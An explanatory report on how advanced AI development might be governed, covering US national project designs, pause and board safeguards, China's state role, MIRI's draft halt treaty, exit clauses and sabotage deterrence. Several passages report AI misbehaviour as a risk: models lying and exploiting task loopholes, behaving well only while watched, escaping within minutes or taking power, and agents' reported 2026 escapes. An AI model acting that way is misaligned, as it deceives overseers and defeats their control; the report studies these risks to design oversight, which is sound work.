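Government research can follow other models. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral prefers the model of the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA for public benefit. That model would suit people who want public ownership, but not Aschenbrenner, because the genome project published its data.

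### Five forms and the laws behind them

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes five forms of US project, which differ in who does the work and how much force the government needs.

| Form | Who does the work | Main legal basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Two or more laboratories, which the government coordinates | Agreements with the companies, with some protection from antitrust law | Rivals may not cooperate |
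| Single contractor | One company that signs willingly | A procurement contract and money from Congress | The government has to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | One laboratory that an agency owns or officials run | Money from Congress, and perhaps a ban on private AGI research | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and chips |
| Nationalisation | A company at first, then a government laboratory | An act of Congress, with compensation | Staff may resign |
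| Legal compulsion | One company under government orders | Title I of the Defense Production Act | Courts may reject such a broad use of the act |

**Consortium.** The IAPS panel considered this the most likely of the five. It lets the government draw on several companies' staff without choosing between the companies, and it might need little public money if they kept paying their own costs. OpenAI has promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-minded project that gets close to AGI and to start assisting it. Companies that pool their research risk breaking antitrust law, but the Defense Production Act offers a defence for some government-approved agreements.

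Under a single-contractor model, a company might welcome a government contract for the money, the legal protection and the influence over safety decisions. It might also fear that the government would use force if the company refused. Fighter jets are a precedent, since the government sets the requirements and a company such as Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft.

**Government laboratory.** IAPS counts a laboratory as governmental if an agency owns most of it or if officials make up most of its management or board. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory qualifies even though a private partner operates it. Senator Sanders's half-ownership proposal would not meet the definition unless officials also held most of the board seats.

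**Nationalisation.** In a midway takeover, the government might take the whole company, only the project team, or just the unfinished weights.

A president could not easily do this alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. The Constitution also requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would probably fail in court. Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, but Congress let its original powers to requisition property lapse in 1953.

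Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also gives him some control over the distribution of scarce materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading might let the government claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, giving it a near-monopoly without buying any companies. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act reaches that far, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

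In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models. He wanted freer use of existing models, a much smaller demand than ordering a company to build AGI.

Force also has practical limits. The government can take over chips and weights, but researchers can quit, and some might move to a foreign competitor. One IAPS panellist warned that military control could exclude foreign citizens, whom the leading companies employ in large numbers. These are good reasons for a government in a hurry to prefer a contract or a consortium.

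### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how a centralised US project to develop AGI might go wrong, and proposes seven safeguards. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in compute and whenever a listed capability appears | Leaders learn of a danger too late, or staff are afraid to report it |
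| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run briefly, and longer pauses need senior approval | Training continues while a warning moves up the hierarchy |
| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts must approve major steps, with legal authority from Congress | Leaders who want speed overrule safety concerns |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests the safety methods, and another estimates the risk of catastrophe | The people managing a risk understate it, or trust a fix that only appears to work |
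| Geopolitics division | Analysts outside the development teams track rivals and plan for crises | The project rushes to win a race that it has misjudged |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with an AI treaty | The government wants a mutual halt but cannot check that others have stopped |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how far they may speed up the work | AI research moves too fast for people to review |

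One person on duty would carry out all requests to pause, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt, but only through that person, because the data centre would have to be cut off from outside networks for security.

The board's main tool would be the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Technical teams would have to present one before training, post-training, any internal use and giving the model access to new systems. Approval would require a supermajority. Nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody can yet make such a calculation for an advanced AI system.

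Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that if the project obeyed her rules, it would probably have to pause until the science improved, which might take years. A government that had launched the project to beat China would then have to choose between keeping the safeguards and pursuing that goal. Congress could make this choice harder to avoid by giving the board legal powers, as she recommends, but it could also take those powers away in an emergency.

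Because her rule lets staff order a pause in training, a spy or disgruntled employee could stop it under the pretence of a safety concern. She would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour. A more cautious version would let staff only request a pause, but that would be too slow if a model could escape within minutes.

### What China directs and what it leaves to companies

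Supporters of an American project often assume that China already has one. Jacob Helberg, a USCC commissioner, said in 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI", according to ThePrint. Chan told Congress in 2026 that Chinese policymakers instead want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and public services. National programmes such as "AI Plus" reflect this goal. Chan's account fits China's published policy better, although that policy would not reveal a secret military programme.

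The Chinese state is nevertheless heavily involved in what its AI companies do.

- **Content.** Since August 2023, chatbots offered to the Chinese public have had to respect "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. These rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China.
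- **Funding.** The state set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan in early 2025.
- **Chips.** In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.
- **Staff and sales abroad.** Officials advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

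The Chinese state is also trying to organise the supply of data. Qazinform's *How China's data strategy could reshape the AI race* summarises a USCC brief on the National Data Administration, founded in 2023, and on government-backed exchanges where companies can trade data sets. Some private companies have been reluctant to take part, which suggests they still have some room to refuse. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models, whose weights anyone can download, help Chinese factories generate valuable industrial data even without the best chips. American limits on training compute would do little to stop that.

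Within these limits, the companies seem to make the main technical decisions themselves, including what to train, when to start and whether to publish the weights. DeepSeek has made AGI its stated goal, although according to Chan the government has not. Publishing the weights meets half of the IAPS test, because it gives the Chinese government, like everyone else, a copy it can use as it likes. There is no public sign that officials decide when these training runs begin or end, which is the other half of the test.

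The Chinese state appears to have strong influence over private developers. An American project like the one Aschenbrenner describes would involve more state control than China is publicly known to exercise.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. It could sabotage data centres, threaten war or rush its own programme.

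Racing also leaves less time to make the system controllable, and a decisive advantage is useless to a government that loses control of the AI providing it. Katzke and Futerman add a third danger, that a race would undermine liberal democracy in the country that wins. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of how dangerous an arms race can be. President Kennedy put the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even.

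The argument for a race still fails if superintelligence would not be decisive. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. A simple example shows what they mean. Suppose the outcomes have these values for the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 | 0 |
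| **US races** | 7 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth only 7 to the United States because it could provoke an attack or end in loss of control. Let p be the probability that China holds back. Restraint is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 7p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 5p, so restraint is better whenever p is above 0.4. If the United States thinks p is lower, it should race, although both countries would prefer that neither did.

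If the value of racing alone rises from 7 to 12, racing is worth 2 + 10p. That is always more than 10p, so trust no longer helps, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute therefore depends largely on how good it would be to win alone, after allowing for the chance of war and of losing control. A government might also value victory more than its citizens would, because it would hold the power.

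Aschenbrenner answers that the race will happen anyway, and that a well-guarded American lead would leave time for caution. He would also offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the United States would not use it to attack them, if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. But the countries with most to fear would have to trust that promise while the United States was gaining the power to break it.

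The trap also applies to private projects. If China feared American superintelligence enough to attack, it would have reason to attack a private company's data centre too. A government project might be more alarming, because a military programme is harder to mistake for an ordinary business. IAPS warns that even confident predictions of an American project could prompt other countries to start their own.

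A government in charge of its country's only AGI project could stop the project and negotiate. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a board could halt training because of a credible danger, and the United States would then tell China, share its evidence if it safely could, and open talks on a treaty.

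## The case for a binding international agreement

If an American project stopped because of a credible danger, foreign developers could carry on and run into the same danger later. MIRI therefore wants governments to stop together, under an agreement that covers every country. Four MIRI researchers, including Scher and Abecassis, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

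### MIRI's argument

MIRI's case rests on four claims.

1. Companies may build superintelligence soon. Several are trying to, and progress could speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research themselves.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its developers intend. Training sets billions or trillions of weights automatically, and no engineer can edit them by hand to install a goal. Developers have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks.
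3. Failure would be permanent. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could take power from people for good, and tests might give no warning, because a model can behave well only while it is being watched.
4. Nobody can remove the danger by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

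If all four claims are true, governments need a way to stop every developer, including their own. The argument is about superintelligence, but the draft agreement would also block AGI, because Scher and colleagues think AGI that automates AI research could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

Critics mostly reject the claims about control. The Knight Institute essay that Thierer recommends argues for protecting likely targets rather than restricting what companies release. Aschenbrenner accepts that the danger is serious but thinks a well-guarded American lead would leave time to deal with it, so he denies that a pause must be mutual to be safe.

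Many AI researchers also put the risk well below MIRI's estimate. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which only 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, which is alarming but means he thinks one is unlikely.

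Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Governments already impose strict safeguards against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. This version of the argument is more persuasive because it assumes less, but it also makes the drawbacks of a halt matter more. Almost any halt would be worthwhile if catastrophe were nearly certain. At 10%, the case for a halt depends on how much it would lower the risk and what new dangers it would create.

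Some people inside the companies also worry about losing control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy, but he did not ask them to stop.

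### The off switch and the halt

The off switch MIRI proposes is the legal, institutional and technical capacity to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere. A halt is the use of that capacity, so a government could support building the switch and still oppose a halt.

MIRI wants work on an off switch to begin now because it could take years, and considers it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. Building the switch would still be quite controversial, because governments would have to register chips, admit inspectors and give somebody the power to shut down a very valuable industry, all before they had agreed that a halt was needed.

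A serious accident might prompt governments to use the switch, and MIRI imagines they would start with a short pause. The United States could pause alone if it was confident that other countries' systems were not yet dangerous, and use its pause as leverage for a global one. MIRI thinks an international pause would be safer and politically easier, though. Governments could then prepare a long moratorium, during which researchers would work on safety and societies would adapt to job losses and new weapons. Companies could still use narrow AI, for example in medicine.

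MIRI warns that an accident serious enough to change minds might also be too serious to recover from. The escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 support that worry, since they led to investigations and new bills but no pause.

MIRI considers the other three trajectories too dangerous. It thinks a US National Project would carry an extremely high risk of losing control of AI, as well as significant risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule. Even if the US won, MIRI thinks power would eventually pass to the AI systems that had secured the victory. Light-Touch carries slightly lower risks of war, because the race would be quieter, and of authoritarianism, because development would be more spread out. But MIRI thinks it does nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and the open release of powerful models would help people who want to make biological weapons. Threats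 of sabotage might hold everyone back for a while, but governments would have to spot dangerous projects in time, and an attack could start a war.

These verdicts depend heavily on the claim that nobody can control superintelligence. Someone who thought alignment was manageable could accept the rest of MIRI's analysis and still prefer light regulation to a national project.

### The 2025 draft agreement

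The United States and China would lead a coalition and form an Executive Council to govern the agreement. The council could add other powerful states later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, and the two governments would also gather their own evidence about each other. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join, because members would get security and access to AI infrastructure, and countries that refused could face sanctions.

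The draft restricts training runs, chips and research.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| More than 16 H100-equivalent chips together | Only in a monitored facility |
| Use of existing AI models | Can continue |
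| Research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the checks | Prohibited |

The chip limit and the training limits work together. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed for a common type of training arithmetic, 16 would take about four years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. A group with one small, unregistered cluster could therefore hardly break the ban. However, it could pass 10^22 operations, the level above which a run needs approval, in about two weeks without seeking that approval.

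The ban starts at a hundredth of the computing power that triggers California's SB 53. It would have prevented some models that are no longer near the frontier, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

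A limit on computing power would not stop progress by itself, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. If training became three times as efficient every year, after four years 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. The draft therefore also bans some research, even though research is much harder to observe than a data centre. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and some machine-learning researchers would have to change fields.

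Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon, and propose building up to it in stages. Once the agreement took effect, inspectors would need continuous physical access to chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves. This monitoring would reduce the number of inspections and leave more chips available for safe uses. The council could also change the training limits or restrict more kinds of research.

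They judged in 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. More than a year has passed, and each improvement in algorithms makes a fixed limit less protective.

### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues think racing to superintelligence would be worse than the agreement, but they concede that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the American lead, create some new routes to authoritarian rule, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

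The benefits lost during a halt could be enormous. If advanced AI would cure major diseases, people it could have saved would die during the halt. Allowing narrow medical AI would reduce this loss, but someone would have to approve the exceptions, because a count of computing operations cannot distinguish a large medical model from a general one.

How long a halt could be justified depends heavily on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a quarter of these deaths, so that each year of delay means 15 million more deaths on average. Suppose too that building it now carries a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people, and that a halt would remove this risk. Building it now would then cause 800 million expected deaths, so a halt could last about 53 years before it led to more deaths than it prevented. The limit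 would be about five years if the risk were 1%, and about 27 years if a halt only cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, since extinction would prevent them from existing.

The loss of the American lead matters most to people who fear China more than they fear AI. MIRI replies that the lead lasts only months and is worthless if it ends in a system that nobody controls. That is a good reply if both countries obey the agreement. But if China secretly trained a powerful model while American companies halted training, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing, so this objection is largely about verification. Under a halt that worked, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, but it would keep its better existing models, and no Chinese company could lawfully train one on the same scale.

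The risk of authoritarianism is harder to dismiss. The agreement would have two governments, one of them a one-party state, decide who may do certain kinds of computing and research. Intelligence agencies would help find chips, and officials would question scientists. MIRI replies that any safe route to advanced AI requires coordination, which leaves fewer parties in control of its development. It thinks the risk would be relatively low if many countries built an off switch together, but much greater if a halt followed a national project, because one country would already have an overwhelming advantage.

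The order of events matters, but this reply helps only if the alternative is a race to superintelligence. For anyone who expects AI to progress more slowly, or to remain controllable, the new powers have serious drawbacks and little benefit. Even people who accept MIRI's view of the danger would want to know how the agreement could end.

### How an agreement could end

Most proposals to limit AI assume that the limits will be temporary, but few explain how governments would know when to lift them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses this problem by describing a hypothetical agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used in training. The parties cannot shut down each other's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They could raise the cap gradually, and a high enough cap would effectively end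 the agreement.

Finke examined comparable agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

He judges possible exit conditions by four standards. In rough order of importance, a condition should reflect the true level of risk, leave states enough freedom to change their minds, make clear when states have met it, and have worked in earlier treaties. The first standard is particularly difficult because companies that want to resume training would try to satisfy the wording of a condition without reducing the danger. Others might try to keep the limits in place after they stopped being useful.

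Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no exit condition could normally end only if every party agreed. This would avoid doubt about whether states had met a condition, but the limits could outlast the danger. A government that saw no lawful way out might refuse to join, or join and later cheat.

A simpler option is a fixed term, with the agreement expiring on a set date unless its members voted to extend it. But the date would have no connection with safety. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could stockpile chips and prepare large training runs, and companies would know when to lobby governments against renewal.

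States could also have a right to withdraw if extraordinary events threatened them. Finke suggests four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to match the members' largest permitted training runs. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members would have time to respond before the newcomer overtook them. But one country may not accept another's reasons for leaving. The United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

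Expert judgement would come closest to measuring the actual risk. A council of specialists might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and recommend ending the agreement if its limits no longer made much difference. Governments could reasonably disagree with the recommendation, though, because one might care more about mass unemployment than the council did and another might tolerate more risk. They may also not want to hand the decision to scientists at all.

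The treaty could instead list technical problems that researchers must solve first, such as proving mathematically that an AI system meets stated safety requirements. It would be easier to agree that a listed problem was solved than that AI was safe. But governments would write the list while they understood the dangers poorly, and might omit the problem that turned out to matter most.

Another option is a joint global project, in which the members would keep the ban on separate frontier projects but let one international laboratory continue, perhaps modelled on CERN as Barnett and Scher suggest. With no rival, the laboratory could take its time. Scher and colleagues object to relying on international bodies before the science improves, because those bodies do not know how to align advanced AI either. The members would also have to agree on who could use the finished model, and a country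 that left could take its scientists' knowledge with it.

Finke recommends a compromise. The limits would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation, founded by the members at the start, would then specify when development could safely resume. This leaves the hardest decision to people who should know more than anyone does now, but governments would have to sign without knowing the conditions for lifting the limits. Their right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances would probably have to reassure them.

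### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Public calls for a ban go much further than any government has. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported doing so. The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and which countries' public would count.

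A few American politicians agree. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

President Trump has refused to slow AI development. He says that slowing down would help China catch up, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. MIRI agrees that a country gains little by pausing alone, but Trump's argument doesn't apply to a halt that also binds China. However, Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out anything like MIRI's draft.

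The Trump administration has nevertheless started talking to China about AI risks. The two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a communication channel for serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

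The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government responsible would have to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. However, the September announcement did not explain what counts as an incident or what each side must report. An investor quoted by the newspaper asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer the call.

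China's foreign ministry welcomed further talks with the United States but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That position is hard to reconcile with MIRI's council, which would begin with only two members.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said before the November summit that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also discussed military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. The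 understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control.

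The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue begins") that another meeting of the dialogue was due on 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

The announced terms do not limit what either country may train. The two governments are also still fighting over the chips MIRI's draft would have them track together. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent said after the summit that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because China was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States and its allies will have less control over the chip supply, and an agreement will depend more on what China lets inspectors see.

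Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to Congress about Chinese AI, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold AI talks with China, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Gilad Abiri's 2026 Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") suggests that the next talks take up a more modest subject, what developers must do before they release a system. A shared standard for release would still let companies in both countries train whatever they liked.

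## Proposals that combine companies, states and treaties

Governments seem unlikely to agree soon on limits to AI training, and many people trust neither private companies nor a national project with AGI. Some writers have therefore proposed arrangements that combine elements of more than one path.

| Design | Who builds | Who owns | Who can stop work | Why a rival might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
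| Open Global Investment | One or more companies | Shareholders around the world | The host government, and perhaps a group of foreign ones | It can buy shares |
| Allied partnership | The US government and companies, with help from allies | The partners, though the US has the most access | The US government | It receives evidence about what the partners are building |
| Threatened sabotage | Any company or state | Whoever builds | Any rival that can sabotage the project | It keeps its own power to stop others |
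| Sabotage threats plus a compute body | An international organisation | The organisation, which gives members access | The organisation, a minority of members, or one state by force | It gets a share of the compute and of the control |

### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies continue building AGI under government rules. People and governments anywhere could buy shares in these companies, and the host government would promise not to seize them. Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. He thinks the present American system is fairly close to his model, so his proposal is partly an argument against nationalisation.

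In the fullest version, a single American company sells shares to private investors, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States. One country might hold up to 20%. Different classes of share could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and only founders and citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy the classes with more votes. Washington could subsidise the company, let it buy its competitors and make it harder for others to get chips.

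The US government could still block a product, or halt development until the company met safety standards, but it would give up the right to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Investors might doubt those promises, so Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres abroad, or giving a group of countries a remote off switch. Each country would regularly send a coded signal to the American data centres, which would shut down if too few signals arrived. In his example, any two-thirds of the countries could stop the data centres until they were satisfied that the US was respecting their rights.

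A Chinese fund with a stake in the leading American company would share in its profits and have some say in its decisions, so China would lose less if that company won the race. Bostrom concedes that such stakes are not enough to make rivals abandon their own projects today. The US government might refuse to allow exports of the most capable systems, and dividends would not protect China from American military AI. He claims only that rivals would have less reason to race against such a company than against a national project or a privately held company.

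He also relies on rich, well-connected shareholders to defend the company against seizure. But they would lose money if the government paused development for safety reasons, and they could use the same influence to prevent a pause.

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer to the world than an American national project. He compares the two by Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to almost 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A national project in which every American had an equal stake, and nobody else had any, would have a coefficient of about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population.

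Those figures are a better guide to who would get the money than to who would have control, because shares can carry different numbers of votes. If founders held 5% of the shares with 1,000 votes each, and the public held the other 95% with one vote each, the founders would have 98% of the votes. Bostrom offers his vote numbers only as an illustration. He would prefer votes to be spread widely, but founders would have to agree to this.

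He thinks his model also compares well with a Manhattan-style project because private investors would pay for it and the company and government could restrain each other. An international laboratory like CERN would treat countries more equally than a national project, but governments would have to fund it and set it up from scratch, and secrets would be hard to keep with staff from all over the world.

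Intelsat, a closer parallel, began as a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. Members' voting power depended largely on how much they invested in the network and used it. Bostrom prefers his own model because private owners would bring money and a personal interest in protecting the project, and because company law already exists. He accepts that other countries might see an AGI version of Intelsat as more legitimate, and might find it easier to protect their profits from American tax.

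None of these models would prevent competition by itself. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building a rival network, Intersputnik. Making any AGI project the only one in the world would require a separate agreement to close the others, and Bostrom admits that states might be more willing to close their own projects for a joint project than for an American company.

### Four institutions and an allied project

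Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives governments a much larger role. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions that countries could build up over years or decades:

1. Domestic regulators would require notice of any training run above a compute threshold, currently about 10^26 operations. Later they might have to approve both the run and the release of the model.
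2. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check companies and data centres against them, and help to spread the benefits of AI. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop its members from exporting large numbers of the best AI chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. This copies the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
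4. A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs.

The scheme depends on controlling the supply of chips. A country that refused the agency's standards could keep the chips it had, but Belfield expects these to fall behind within months or years. The agreement would need only the United States and the few allies that dominate the supply chain. It would also give everyone else more reason to smuggle chips or make their own.

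Belfield models the partnership on the American-led F-35 fighter programme, in which allied governments share the cost. The AI data centres would be in the United States, under American security. Allies would contribute money, researchers, energy and their part of the chip supply chain. Licensed organisations in each member country could run the finished models. If the first model succeeded, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, which would push private frontier projects to join it or settle for smaller models.

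Belfield would leave China out of the partnership because he considers the risk of espionage too high. The partnership could still send China edited risk assessments and details of coming training runs. He thinks China would also fear a surprise attack less, since the US would struggle to win over several allies and companies in secret.

He then ranks three kinds of Western project on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

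| Property | Corporate | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits widely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: no release until tests show that the system is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: no harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: little risk of conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by whoever deploys it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
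| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield does not add up the ranks, which do not measure how large the gaps are. A total would still favour the allied project, with 10 against 16 for each of the others.

Several of its first-place rankings depend on allies restraining the United States. Yet Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and only notify or consult its partners, because voting could lead to deadlock. An unhappy ally could withdraw its money or chip-making equipment. That threat is serious while the partnership is planning its next data centre, but much weaker once a finished model is running on American soil. Belfield also points out that East Asian allies rely on the US for their defence. His account of the Manhattan Project is discouraging, since Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, and the US then shut them out of decisions and denied them the bomb. The scores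 for safety and misuse would be easier to defend if allies could veto a training run.

The scores for avoiding a race and keeping the peace are even more doubtful. An allied bloc would have a bigger lead over China than the US would have alone, and would keep the best chips from China. Belfield counts the lead as an advantage because it would leave time for testing, but China might see it as a reason to act before the lead became permanent. If China found the allied project the most threatening of the three and private companies the least, the allied project would fall to third place on both properties, and all three totals would be 14.

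Feasibility also deserves more weight than each of the other six criteria, because a partnership that never starts has none of the other advantages. Belfield ranks the allied project last on feasibility, and he does not expect his comparison to settle the debate. He also warns that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made huge data centres less important.

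### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Belfield hopes to reassure China, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that reassurance may fail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now at Meta. They expect powerful states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

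In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), like Katzke and Futerman, think a state about to lose the race to superintelligence would have a strong reason to interfere before the winner finished. They think it would also have the means, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

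Barnett and Scher describe how the sabotage could escalate in steps, from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. They think such a regime may be the default, so states could end up in one that nobody had planned.

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but sabotage would interrupt a project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. The saboteur's identity therefore matters less, because a government may hold back if it expects somebody to wreck its project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

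*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments make deterrence between rival AI projects safer by discussing which activities would provoke sabotage, agreeing on inspections and not hardening their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a race. Data centres would also be far from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan for a heavily guarded American project, since deterrence requires each side to leave its most valuable AI assets vulnerable to attack.

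Governments would first have to know what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that they could miss a real advance or attack a harmless project. Counting chips and data centres probably does not predict progress accurately. If one project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency detects 90% of such bids but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary projects, about 73% of its alarms will be false.

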